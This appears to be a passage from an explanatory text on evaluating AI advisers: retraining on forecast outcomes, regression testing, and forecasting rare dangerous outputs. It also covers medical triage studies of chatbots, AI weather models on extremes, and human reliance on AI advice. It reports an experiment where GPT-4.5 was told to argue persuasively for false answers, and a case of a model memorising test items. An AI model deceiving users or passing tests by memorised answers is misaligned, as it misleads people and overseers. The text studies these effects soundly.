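Forecasting tournaments provide a growing supply of questions with known outcomes, which developers can use to retrain a model. The model forecasts each question several times, and the developer rewards each forecast using a proper score, such as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it is more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that earned high rewards.

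A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model sometimes says 70% and sometimes 95%. The 95% forecast earns the higher reward whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten. Over many questions, though, the 70% forecast has the better average Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.27. By the formula for comparing two advisers, it takes about 105 independent questions of this kind to detect the difference reliably. Training on a handful of outcomes could therefore make a model more overconfident, even with a proper score.

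Related questions make this worse, as they do in scoring forecasters. If most of the training questions come from a year when share prices rose, the model may learn to forecast rises. A developer can guard against this by training on several separate periods and testing on another.

The test should use only questions that opened after training ended, to avoid the leakage that affects backtests. It should also compare the retrained model with the old model plus a correction curve fitted to the same resolved questions. The results would suggest that the retrained model has learned something about the events only if it outperforms the corrected old model.

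The gains may also carry over only partly to new subjects, as happened when researchers retrained models to state their confidence more accurately on mathematics. A model retrained on elections and interest rates may improve less on a shopkeeper's question about sales.

### New versions that break what worked

Retraining can also cause **catastrophic forgetting**, in which a model loses its ability on earlier tasks when it trains on new ones. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from the damage to written notes, which rewriting distorts even when the tasks stay the same. Developers have to test for forgetting because nobody can read what has changed inside the model.

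Comparing average scores is not enough. Suppose an old version gets 900 of 1,000 stored cases right and a new one gets 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new version has corrected 60 errors, repeated 40 and introduced another 40. A user reading the announcement would see only a two-point rise in accuracy. But someone who relied on the old version for one of the 40 cases that only the new version gets wrong is now worse off.

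Some of the 40 may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days. The developer can check by running the old version twice. If 30 of its right answers turn wrong on the second run, the new version is probably responsible for only about ten of the 40. Without this check, a developer might look for the cause of random changes or dismiss real regressions as random.

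An old correction curve can also make a new version's stated confidence less accurate. Suppose the old version was right 75% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, so the developer shows users 75% instead. If the new version is right 88% of the time when it states 90%, the same correction makes it look 13 points less reliable than it is. The developer has to refit the curve for each version, using that version's answers to questions with known outcomes.

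The archive of solved cases that Tang and colleagues use for notes could also be used to test new versions of a model. Before release, the developer runs the new version on the archive, examines every case it now gets wrong and weighs the harm each error would do. The archive is no longer a fair test if the developer then trains the model on those cases until it passes them all. The model may have learned the particular answers, as GPT-5.4 did with exact copies of its puzzles, and still fail on a patient with slightly different symptoms. The developer therefore needs to test it on similar cases kept out of training.

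## Stress tests on rare, high-stakes cases

Few users have emergencies, so an archive of solved cases will contain few of them, and it can take hundreds of thousands of ordinary messages to show that an adviser rarely misses one. Instead of waiting for that many messages, testers write emergencies themselves, pick real ones out of large sets of records, or use the near-failures in a small test to estimate the results of a much larger one.

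### Writing the cases

A test made of written cases can consist entirely of emergencies, including ones that a hospital sees once a decade. The main assumption is that the adviser responds to a test case as it would to a real patient's message. The doctors who write the cases must also be right about the answers, because there are no outcomes to check them against.

Storm researchers can use a weather model to help invent test cases. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the initial weather that would make the storm turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did before it hit the American coast in 2012. The altered storm followed a track like Sandy's and was more intense, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. If the weather model is accurate, such a storm could happen.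 Doctors who invent test patients have no equations to rule out impossible combinations of symptoms.

### Oversampling and reweighting real cases

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 old messages, and its records show that 100 came from people with an emergency. Its doctors have time to check a chatbot's answers to 400. A random 400 would probably contain no emergencies, so the doctors check all 100 emergencies and a random 300 of the other 99,900. Giving emergencies a larger share of the sample than they have of all the messages is called **oversampling**.

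To get an overall error rate, the doctors have to undo the distortion by **reweighting**. Each emergency stands for itself, while each of the other 300 messages stands for 333. If w is the number of messages that a checked one stands for, and e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

Error rate = Σ we / Σ w

Suppose the chatbot gets 10 of the emergencies and 15 of the other messages wrong. The raw error rate is 25 in 400, or 6.3%. The reweighted rate is (10 + 15 × 333)/100,000, or 5.0%. The doctors also learn that the chatbot missed 10% of emergencies, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 18%, whereas a random sample of 400 could have given them almost no information about that rate.

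The method assumes that the records identify the emergencies correctly. If one of the 300 supposedly ordinary messages came from someone with an unrecorded heart attack, and the chatbot missed it, that message would count as 333 missed emergencies, even though the records list only 100 emergencies of any kind. People who never reached the hospital are the most likely to be mislabelled in this way.

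### Extrapolating from the worst results

A test of 1,000 messages may produce no dangerous answers, even though some of those messages could produce one if repeated. A language model's answers vary, so a tester can send the same message many times and find, for example, that it produces a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast the worst case in a much larger set of messages.

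Let p be the chance that a given message produces the bad answer. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of messages with a score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies −log p by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.75. The tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others.

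| Messages | −log₁₀ p at the threshold | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 messages has a one-in-100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, mostly by forecasting whether a model would give out dangerous information that it should withhold. They used 100 to 1,000 test messages to forecast the highest probability of such a response to any single message among 10,000 to 90,000. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time,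 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, since they may lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

Extrapolation mainly assumes that the test messages come from the same source as the messages the chatbot receives in use. It also assumes that the ten highest scores show the shape of the tail. Suppose one message in 50,000 comes from someone with a rare disease that the chatbot always mistakes for flu. A sample of 1,000 will probably contain no such message, and the failure can't be predicted from the scores of the others. Extrapolation is better suited to failures that develop gradually, where some messages in the sample already have a small chance of a bad answer.

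### ChatGPT Health and four emergency vignettes

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on written cases between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. They wrote each of 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with test results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a remark played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. The team sent ChatGPT Health all 960 resulting messages.

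The prompt required the system to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first. Three doctors had chosen the correct answers based on published guidelines.

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Its most quoted result is that the system under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), recommending less urgent care than they required. All 64 responses came from four vignettes about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In a supplementary test on 27 January, the team tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta.

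| Emergency | Missed, with test results | Missed, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Including the textbook emergencies would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on how many difficult cases the researchers chose to include.

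The number of responses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the peer reviews published with the article by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one reviewer objected that the variants hardly changed the answers, so the system had not faced 960 separate tests. The formula for correlated questions supports this objection, because the miss rates differ so much between the four vignettes that the 64 emergency responses carry about as much information as six independent ones.

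*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result from the same data: ChatGPT Health was right on 80.0% of the 60 reference cases. These are the variants with no reassuring remark and no obstacle to care. The result doesn't conflict with the 52%, because only four of the 60 are clear emergencies. Half of the cases also have two acceptable answers, which makes them easier. Over all 960 responses, the system was right 96% of the time on those cases and 66% on the rest.

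Reweighting the cases to match real use would still leave overall accuracy barely affected by errors on emergencies. On cases with one right answer, accuracy was 35.2% at level A, 93.0% at B (semi-urgent), 76.9% at C and 48.4% at D (emergencies). If 60% of real users could stay at home (A), 25% should see a doctor within weeks (B), 14% within two days (C), and 1% should go to hospital at once (D), overall accuracy would be about 56%. Correcting every emergency error would raise it by only half a point, although those might be the only errors that cost a life.

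The system also had to state its confidence, which averaged 79.3% for right answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. If these averages cover all 960 responses, overall confidence was about 79%, close to the overall accuracy of 81%, so the system was well calibrated on average. But its confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong answers. Within a single vignette, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no reliable link between confidence and accuracy.

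The 16 variants are more useful for measuring the effect of a single change, because the rest of the message stays the same. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, a reassuring remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of these shifts were towards less urgent care, according to the paper's abstract, but the majority was only 21 of 40.

The team also tested whether a message directing users to a suicide helpline appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts. The message appeared inconsistently: for one high-risk patient, it was in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with them. There is much weaker evidence that the alerts were inverted relative to clinical risk, as a senior author says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution. The message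 appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not, a small difference that comes from only seven scenarios.

### The replication on six other models

OpenAI told the medical news site Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Few patients ask for a single-letter answer, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format affects the result. They gave the 60 reference cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. For two of the formats, they had each case rewritten as a patient might put it, without changing the medical facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites.

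| Format | Accuracy on 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but under-triage tripled between the first and third rows. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters, and every free-text miss was an answer they marked C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers were more urgent than that letter suggests. For the asthma patient without test results, the tested models typically advised a same-day visit to an urgent care clinic or an emergency department, but the four-letter scale has no letter for same-day care.

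Another experiment used an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models scored 25 in both formats. Free-text answers looked safer in this case, but letter answers looked safer on the original study's emergencies, so neither format is safer in general. An earlier version of the paper covered only the first set of experiments, and its title attributed the failures to format and "not model capability". The researchers have since narrowed the title and dropped the general claim that natural conversation corrects triage errors.

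The 17% and the 52% are not directly comparable because the 17% comes from reference cases only and the 52% from all 16 variants. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four reference emergencies, or 25%, but four cases are too few to distinguish that rate from the other models' 17%. Results can differ a lot between variants. On the ketoacidosis vignette without test results, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a reassuring remark but in only one of the eight with such a remark.

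The prompt's format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's failure on asthma. In the replication, the six other models were given the original prompt and sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16 responses, including the reference case. Ramaswamy and colleagues thus established that, at least in that week and that format, the product repeatedly gave less urgent advice than the guidelines required for a particular asthma attack, but the work of Fraile Navarro and colleagues established that a failure rate from a single format can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

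The study could not establish how much of the difference between formats came from the advice itself. Each format produced a new response, so a model may have changed its recommendation, or the conversion to letters may have misrepresented it. The study also could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region.

Part of the dispute is over the right answer. The doctor who audited the replication disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department, although the original team based that answer on two asthma guidelines. One doctor's view can't overturn the guidelines, but if the auditor is right, most of the 33 misses were reasonable advice.

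Neither study can show what share of real emergencies a chatbot misses, because neither used messages from real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued during peer review that tidy vignettes are a best case, so real error rates are probably higher. The models' 84.4% accuracy on patient-style messages with one-letter answers is some evidence against this, but those messages still contained every relevant fact, whereas real patients leave things out.

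A real conversation also continues after the first answer. About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies in advance, so a test can score the advice at the end of the conversation. Trials with members of the public also measure what people do with the advice.

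### Psychiatric emergencies

The four-vignette problem is less severe in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), which used 112 vignettes. For each of 28 combinations of a psychiatric condition and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect, a language model wrote a case at each of four levels of urgency. A psychiatrist then screened all the cases. A quarter were emergencies, far more than in ordinary use.

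The 15 chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The published interval is wide, 1.8% to 15.9%, because the responses come from only 28 emergency vignettes and related chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. If the 415 responses were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 8%. When the researchers used the consensus of practising clinicians as the answer key, the chatbots missed 35 of 430 emergencies, or 8.1%.

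The low miss rate came with many false alarms. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent. Accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8% across the chatbots, and it was 19.6% on cases that needed an assessment within a week. A program that told everybody to seek help immediately would miss no emergencies and be right 25% of the time. The chatbots were more accurate than that, but they also tended to overstate urgency. This may be a good trade for someone who considers a missed emergency far worse than a wasted visit, but a hospital would have to see the extra patients.

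The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 misses, but also in 95.6% of all their answers. At that rate, there would be about a 36% chance of high confidence in all 23 misses even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy. The result is therefore little evidence that the chatbots were especially sure of their worst errors. The ratings don't help to identify errors, which made up about half of the answers.

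The misses resembled ChatGPT Health's failures on asthma. The chatbots often recognised that a person was deteriorating badly, then recommended care within 24–48 hours because the person wasn't actively suicidal or violent. ChatGPT Health had reassured asthma patients by pointing out that they could still speak in full sentences. In both studies, the absence of a classic warning sign seems to have outweighed the signs that were present. A test built only from textbook emergencies would not detect this error.

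*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models in August 2026, using ordinary messages in Chinese and letting the models answer freely. Four of them recognised all 25 emergencies in all three attempts. This may have been an easier test than the asthma vignettes, because most of the conditions had distinctive signs and advice to go to hospital "as soon as possible" counted as an emergency recommendation. Even a perfect score on 25 cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 11%.

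That study also counts a case as missed if the model misses it in any of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 6.7% of emergencies per response but 12% by this stricter measure. The per-response rate is the risk to a patient who asks once, while the stricter measure shows how many kinds of emergency the model can get wrong. The stricter rate tends to rise with the number of attempts, so it is comparable only between tests that use the same number.

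### Real emergency department records

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on records of real patients instead of invented ones. The records covered 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. The models read each patient's age, symptoms and recorded vital signs, and assigned one of five levels of urgency. The study compared these with the levels doctors had assigned at the time.

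Agreement between the models and the doctors was measured with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The best model, from DeepSeek, scored 0.467, and GPT-5 in its fast mode scored 0.176. The DeepSeek model chose the same urgency level as the doctors in 59.4% of cases according to the results table, though the abstract gives 61.7%. All seven models tended to choose more urgent levels than the doctors did.

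This looks much worse than the 80% or so on written cases, but the tasks differ. The hospital used five levels rather than four, and for half of the ChatGPT Health cases either of two levels counted as right. The hospital records were also less complete than the written cases, and although most patients had vital signs on record, some had none. The models date from 2025 and are now old.

The study is large but provides little evidence about the rarest cases. Its agreement figures combine all five levels, so they don't show how often the models missed the most urgent patients. The closest result comes from the models' choice of department for each patient. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest overall accuracy at this, but that average concealed a weakness in identifying patients for the Shock Room, which takes those in critical condition, for whom delay is most dangerous. Its F1 score there, which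 accounts for both missed patients and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.185, compared with 0.872 for eye patients.

The models also erred in opposite directions when they predicted which patients the hospital would admit. GPT-5 in its fast mode identified fewer than 25% of those admitted, while Qwen identified about 79% but flagged many patients who went home.

The large sample can't make up for the weak standard of comparison. The researchers did not follow up with the patients, so a model that disagreed with a doctor counted as wrong even if the patient's later condition showed it was right. The records also cover only people who had already decided to go to hospital. A chatbot used at home has to advise people who are still deciding, who may have milder or less obvious symptoms. The records therefore provide a realistic mix of cases for one setting, but using them to judge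 home advice would require the same kind of assumption as using written cases.

### AI weather models and record-breaking events

Even in weather forecasting, where instruments measure the outcomes, researchers disagree about how well AI handles extremes. Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of physics, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. The AI models now often beat the physics-based ones on average. But a record-breaking event is more extreme than anything measured at that place before, so there is reason to expect AI to do worse on it.

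Early results suggested that AI weather models do poorly on rare extremes. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues stated their finding in the title of a 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined "gray swan" cyclones, which are plausible but stronger than any storm in a model's training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) credits the two groups with exposing substantial shortcomings and raising the concern that AI models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data.

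Another early test showed the same gap between average performance and performance on rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than those models on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

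*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) reported the opposite for extreme heat. It compared AI models that give probabilities against the ensemble from ECMWF, the European weather centre. The ensemble is a set of physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The AI models were better in every region and at every forecast length tested. They missed fewer records and gave better-calibrated probabilities for extreme temperatures. Weather station measurements confirmed the result.

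Wessel and colleagues blame many of the earlier findings on comparisons between single-value forecasts of different quantities. Suppose tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 45°C and an 80% chance of reaching 39°C, and the local record is 44°C. An AI model trained to minimise its squared error will forecast the average, 40.2°C, and so never forecast a record on such a day. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible version of tomorrow, so it forecasts 45°C about one time in five. On the days when the record is broken, the physics-based model looks better. Over all such days, though, its average squared error is twice the AI model's.

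A forecast of a 20% chance of a record avoids the problem, because a proper score can reward it whether or not the record is broken. Looking only at record days is also misleading because a program that forecast a record every day would never miss one.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reaches a similar conclusion for storms. It tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. It scored them with a version of the Brier score for quantities such as wind speed, which averages the squared error over every possible threshold. The two models already in operational use beat the European ensemble by a larger relative margin near cyclones than over the whole globe.

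The later studies also used different AI models, so some of the reversal may reflect real improvement rather than different scoring. The results for record heat also may not hold for other kinds of extremes. A model may have learned to predict a heatwave that is unprecedented in one place from similar heatwaves elsewhere, but a typhoon that turns suddenly may have few precedents anywhere.

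## Experiments with people who take the advice

An accurate forecast of record heat protects people only if they act on it, and the same is true of medical advice. Users' decisions can be less accurate than their adviser because they may leave out important facts, misread the answer, reject correct advice or follow wrong advice.

Suppose a user would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, and an adviser would get 80 right. If their errors are independent, the adviser is right on 32 of the user's 40 errors and wrong on 12 of the user's 60 right answers. A user who takes the adviser's answer only in those 32 cases ends up with 92 right answers, and one who takes it only in those 12 cases ends up with 48. A user who takes it in half of each group gains 16 right answers and loses 6, for a total of 70, which is ten fewer than the adviser would get alone.

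Wolczynski and colleagues cite a survey that found 56 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people did worse with AI help than they could have done alone. The survey shows that an accurate adviser can make decisions worse, though not how common the problem is. Advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the user, and experts can spend a long time resolving such contradictions.

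### Chatbots and the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

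Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers preregistered the comparison between groups, then added tests of the models without users.

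| | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. About 43% of all responses identified the right level of care, and no model group differed significantly from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

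The study's most striking result, the fall from about 95% to under 34.5%, exaggerates the harm to decisions, because a patient who goes to hospital for the wrong reason still gets treated. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average, so the loss there was about 13 points, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The scoring of conditions also favoured long lists, because one match was enough, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

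The fall had two causes. The models' replies included a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when the models had the full scenario, which suggests that participants hadn't passed on all the facts. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models' replies contained 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in participants' answers were correct, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

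Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made errors of their own, such as one response that recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In another case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only the second person said the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The first answer was still dangerous, because the model gave it without asking how the headache began.

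Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients got much better help from the chatbots than people did, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario only weakly predicted people's choices of care and showed no relation to how often people named a relevant condition.

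Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that patients should not yet use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The study supports this advice for diagnosis, where the control group did better. It gives less support for triage, because the control group chose the right level of care no more often than chatbot users.

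### When a less accurate adviser is more useful

People might choose better among a chatbot's suggestions if its confidence showed which ones to trust. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers work out how much this discrimination is worth to a user. Their ideal user follows the adviser whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than the user is. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

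s × a + (1 − s) × u

where s is the share of cases in which the user follows the adviser, a is the adviser's accuracy in those cases, and u is the user's own accuracy in the rest.

A less accurate adviser can lead to better decisions. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time without advice. Adviser P is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence, so the user should always follow it and will be right 70% of the time. Adviser Q is right only 65% of the time, but it accurately states 95% confidence on half of the cases and 35% on the other half. The user should follow Q on the first half and ignore it on the second, and will then be right (95% + 60%)/2, or 77.5%, of the time.

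This works only if the user is right on more than 45% of the cases where Q is unsure, since (95% + 45%)/2 equals P's 70%. If those cases are hard for people too, and the user is right on only 40% of them, accuracy with Q is 67.5% and P is the better choice. Li and Steyvers' model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the user does equally well whatever the adviser's confidence. They do point out that someone who is guessing should always follow the adviser, and so should choose the more accurate one.

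They tested the idea on 110 people, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise. The correct answer appeared after each of the 100 trials. Discrimination in the table is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The last column, calculated from Li and Steyvers' formula, shows what an ideal user would achieve if their own accuracy were the same on every trial.

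| Assistant's accuracy | Discrimination | Participants' accuracy after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 78% |

Participants were right about 55% of the time before they received advice. The assistant in the last row was no more accurate than they were, yet it helped them significantly more than the first three assistants, which were all more accurate than it was.

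However, Gemma's stated confidence reached a discrimination of only 0.77 in the controlled tests, even after retraining, which is far below 0.99. Raising discrimination from 0.50 to 0.76 added only two points in this experiment. By the same formula, an assistant with 55% accuracy and a discrimination of 0.76 would bring participants to about 65%, slightly below the 66% they could get by always following the first assistant. So better discrimination can outweigh lower accuracy, but current stated confidence probably discriminates too poorly to make up for an 11-point deficit in accuracy.

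*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested other ways to show people when an adviser may be wrong. Its 272 participants guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000, most of them with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the model's confidence in each answer. Others saw its accuracy on similar people, as estimated by a second model that had learned from the first one's mistakes. Both helped participants judge when to trust the model, and the accuracy estimates seemed slightly more helpful. The researchers deliberately made both imperfect, so that half of the model's errors came with a high figure and users could not have spotted those errors from the figure alone.

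### How people judge an adviser over time

Participants in both experiments learned the right answer after each decision, so they could work out how far to trust the adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who received this feedback with people who did not.

Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer even if it was false. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often students then adopted the adviser's answer.

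| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students relied much more on the adviser with the good record when they got feedback, but without feedback the record made no significant difference. According to the abstract, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 48% of students and the one that was always right persuaded 38%, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

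Feedback did not always protect students. In the third row, the adviser argued for a wrong answer after giving four right ones, and it talked two-thirds of students out of a correct answer in which their average confidence had been about 95%. Those students were right to learn from the record, but they concluded too much from it. Four right answers are weak evidence here, as they would have been on the four emergency vignettes. A chatbot that has been right about a user's sore throats might persuade them to ignore a heart attack in the same way.

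Students trusted the adviser from the beginning, before it had built a good record, and those who received feedback lost trust when it was wrong. On the first question, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it, and on the fourth it persuaded 35%. Without feedback, the rate did not clearly change over time. In another experiment, which gave feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

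Students could sometimes recognise a false argument without any feedback. In the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about a question the student was confident about. When the adviser disagreed, it persuaded the student 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where students were unsure, it was no more persuasive when it was right. So people seem best at spotting bad advice on subjects they already know something about, where they least need an adviser.

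### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who never learn the outcomes can still notice how often an adviser agrees with them. Suppose a user is right with probability u on two-option questions and an adviser with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

Chance of agreement = ua + (1 − u)(1 − a) = (1 − u) + (2u − 1)a

Users who are right more than half the time agree more often with a more accurate adviser. A user who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62.6% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on 54.2%. Agreement is a weaker clue to the adviser's accuracy for less knowledgeable users, and someone who is right half the time learns nothing from it.

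In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024), Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine experiments on whether people use this clue. They analysed data from 360 participants, who judged which of two boxes held more dots or when historical events had happened. Participants tried two computer-generated advisers and then chose between them. The table shows how often they chose the first adviser in each pair.

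| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

With feedback, people strongly preferred the more accurate adviser. Without it, they preferred the adviser who agreed with them more often in both tasks, but recognised the more accurate one only in the dots task. The formula helps explain why they didn't in the dates task. Participants were right on only 59% of the date questions, so the two advisers' rates of agreement with them differed by less than four percentage points. Participants had 15 questions with each adviser, but would have needed about 2,700 to detect such a gap reliably.

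Jaquiery and Yeung expected people without feedback to choose an agreeing adviser over an accurate one, but found no consistent preference. Some participants always chose the agreeing adviser and others always chose the accurate one. The effect of feedback on the preference for agreement is also uncertain, because the difference between 63% and 52% was not significant. In an earlier study, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback said they trusted agreeing advisers more, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. The advisers' accuracy still affected how much the advice changed people's confidence.

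The formula also helps explain why students without feedback learned so little about GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had been right on two and wrong on two, and the adviser agreed with the student on two. Agreement therefore carried no information about the adviser's accuracy. People may learn somewhat more in ordinary use, where they are usually right more than half the time.

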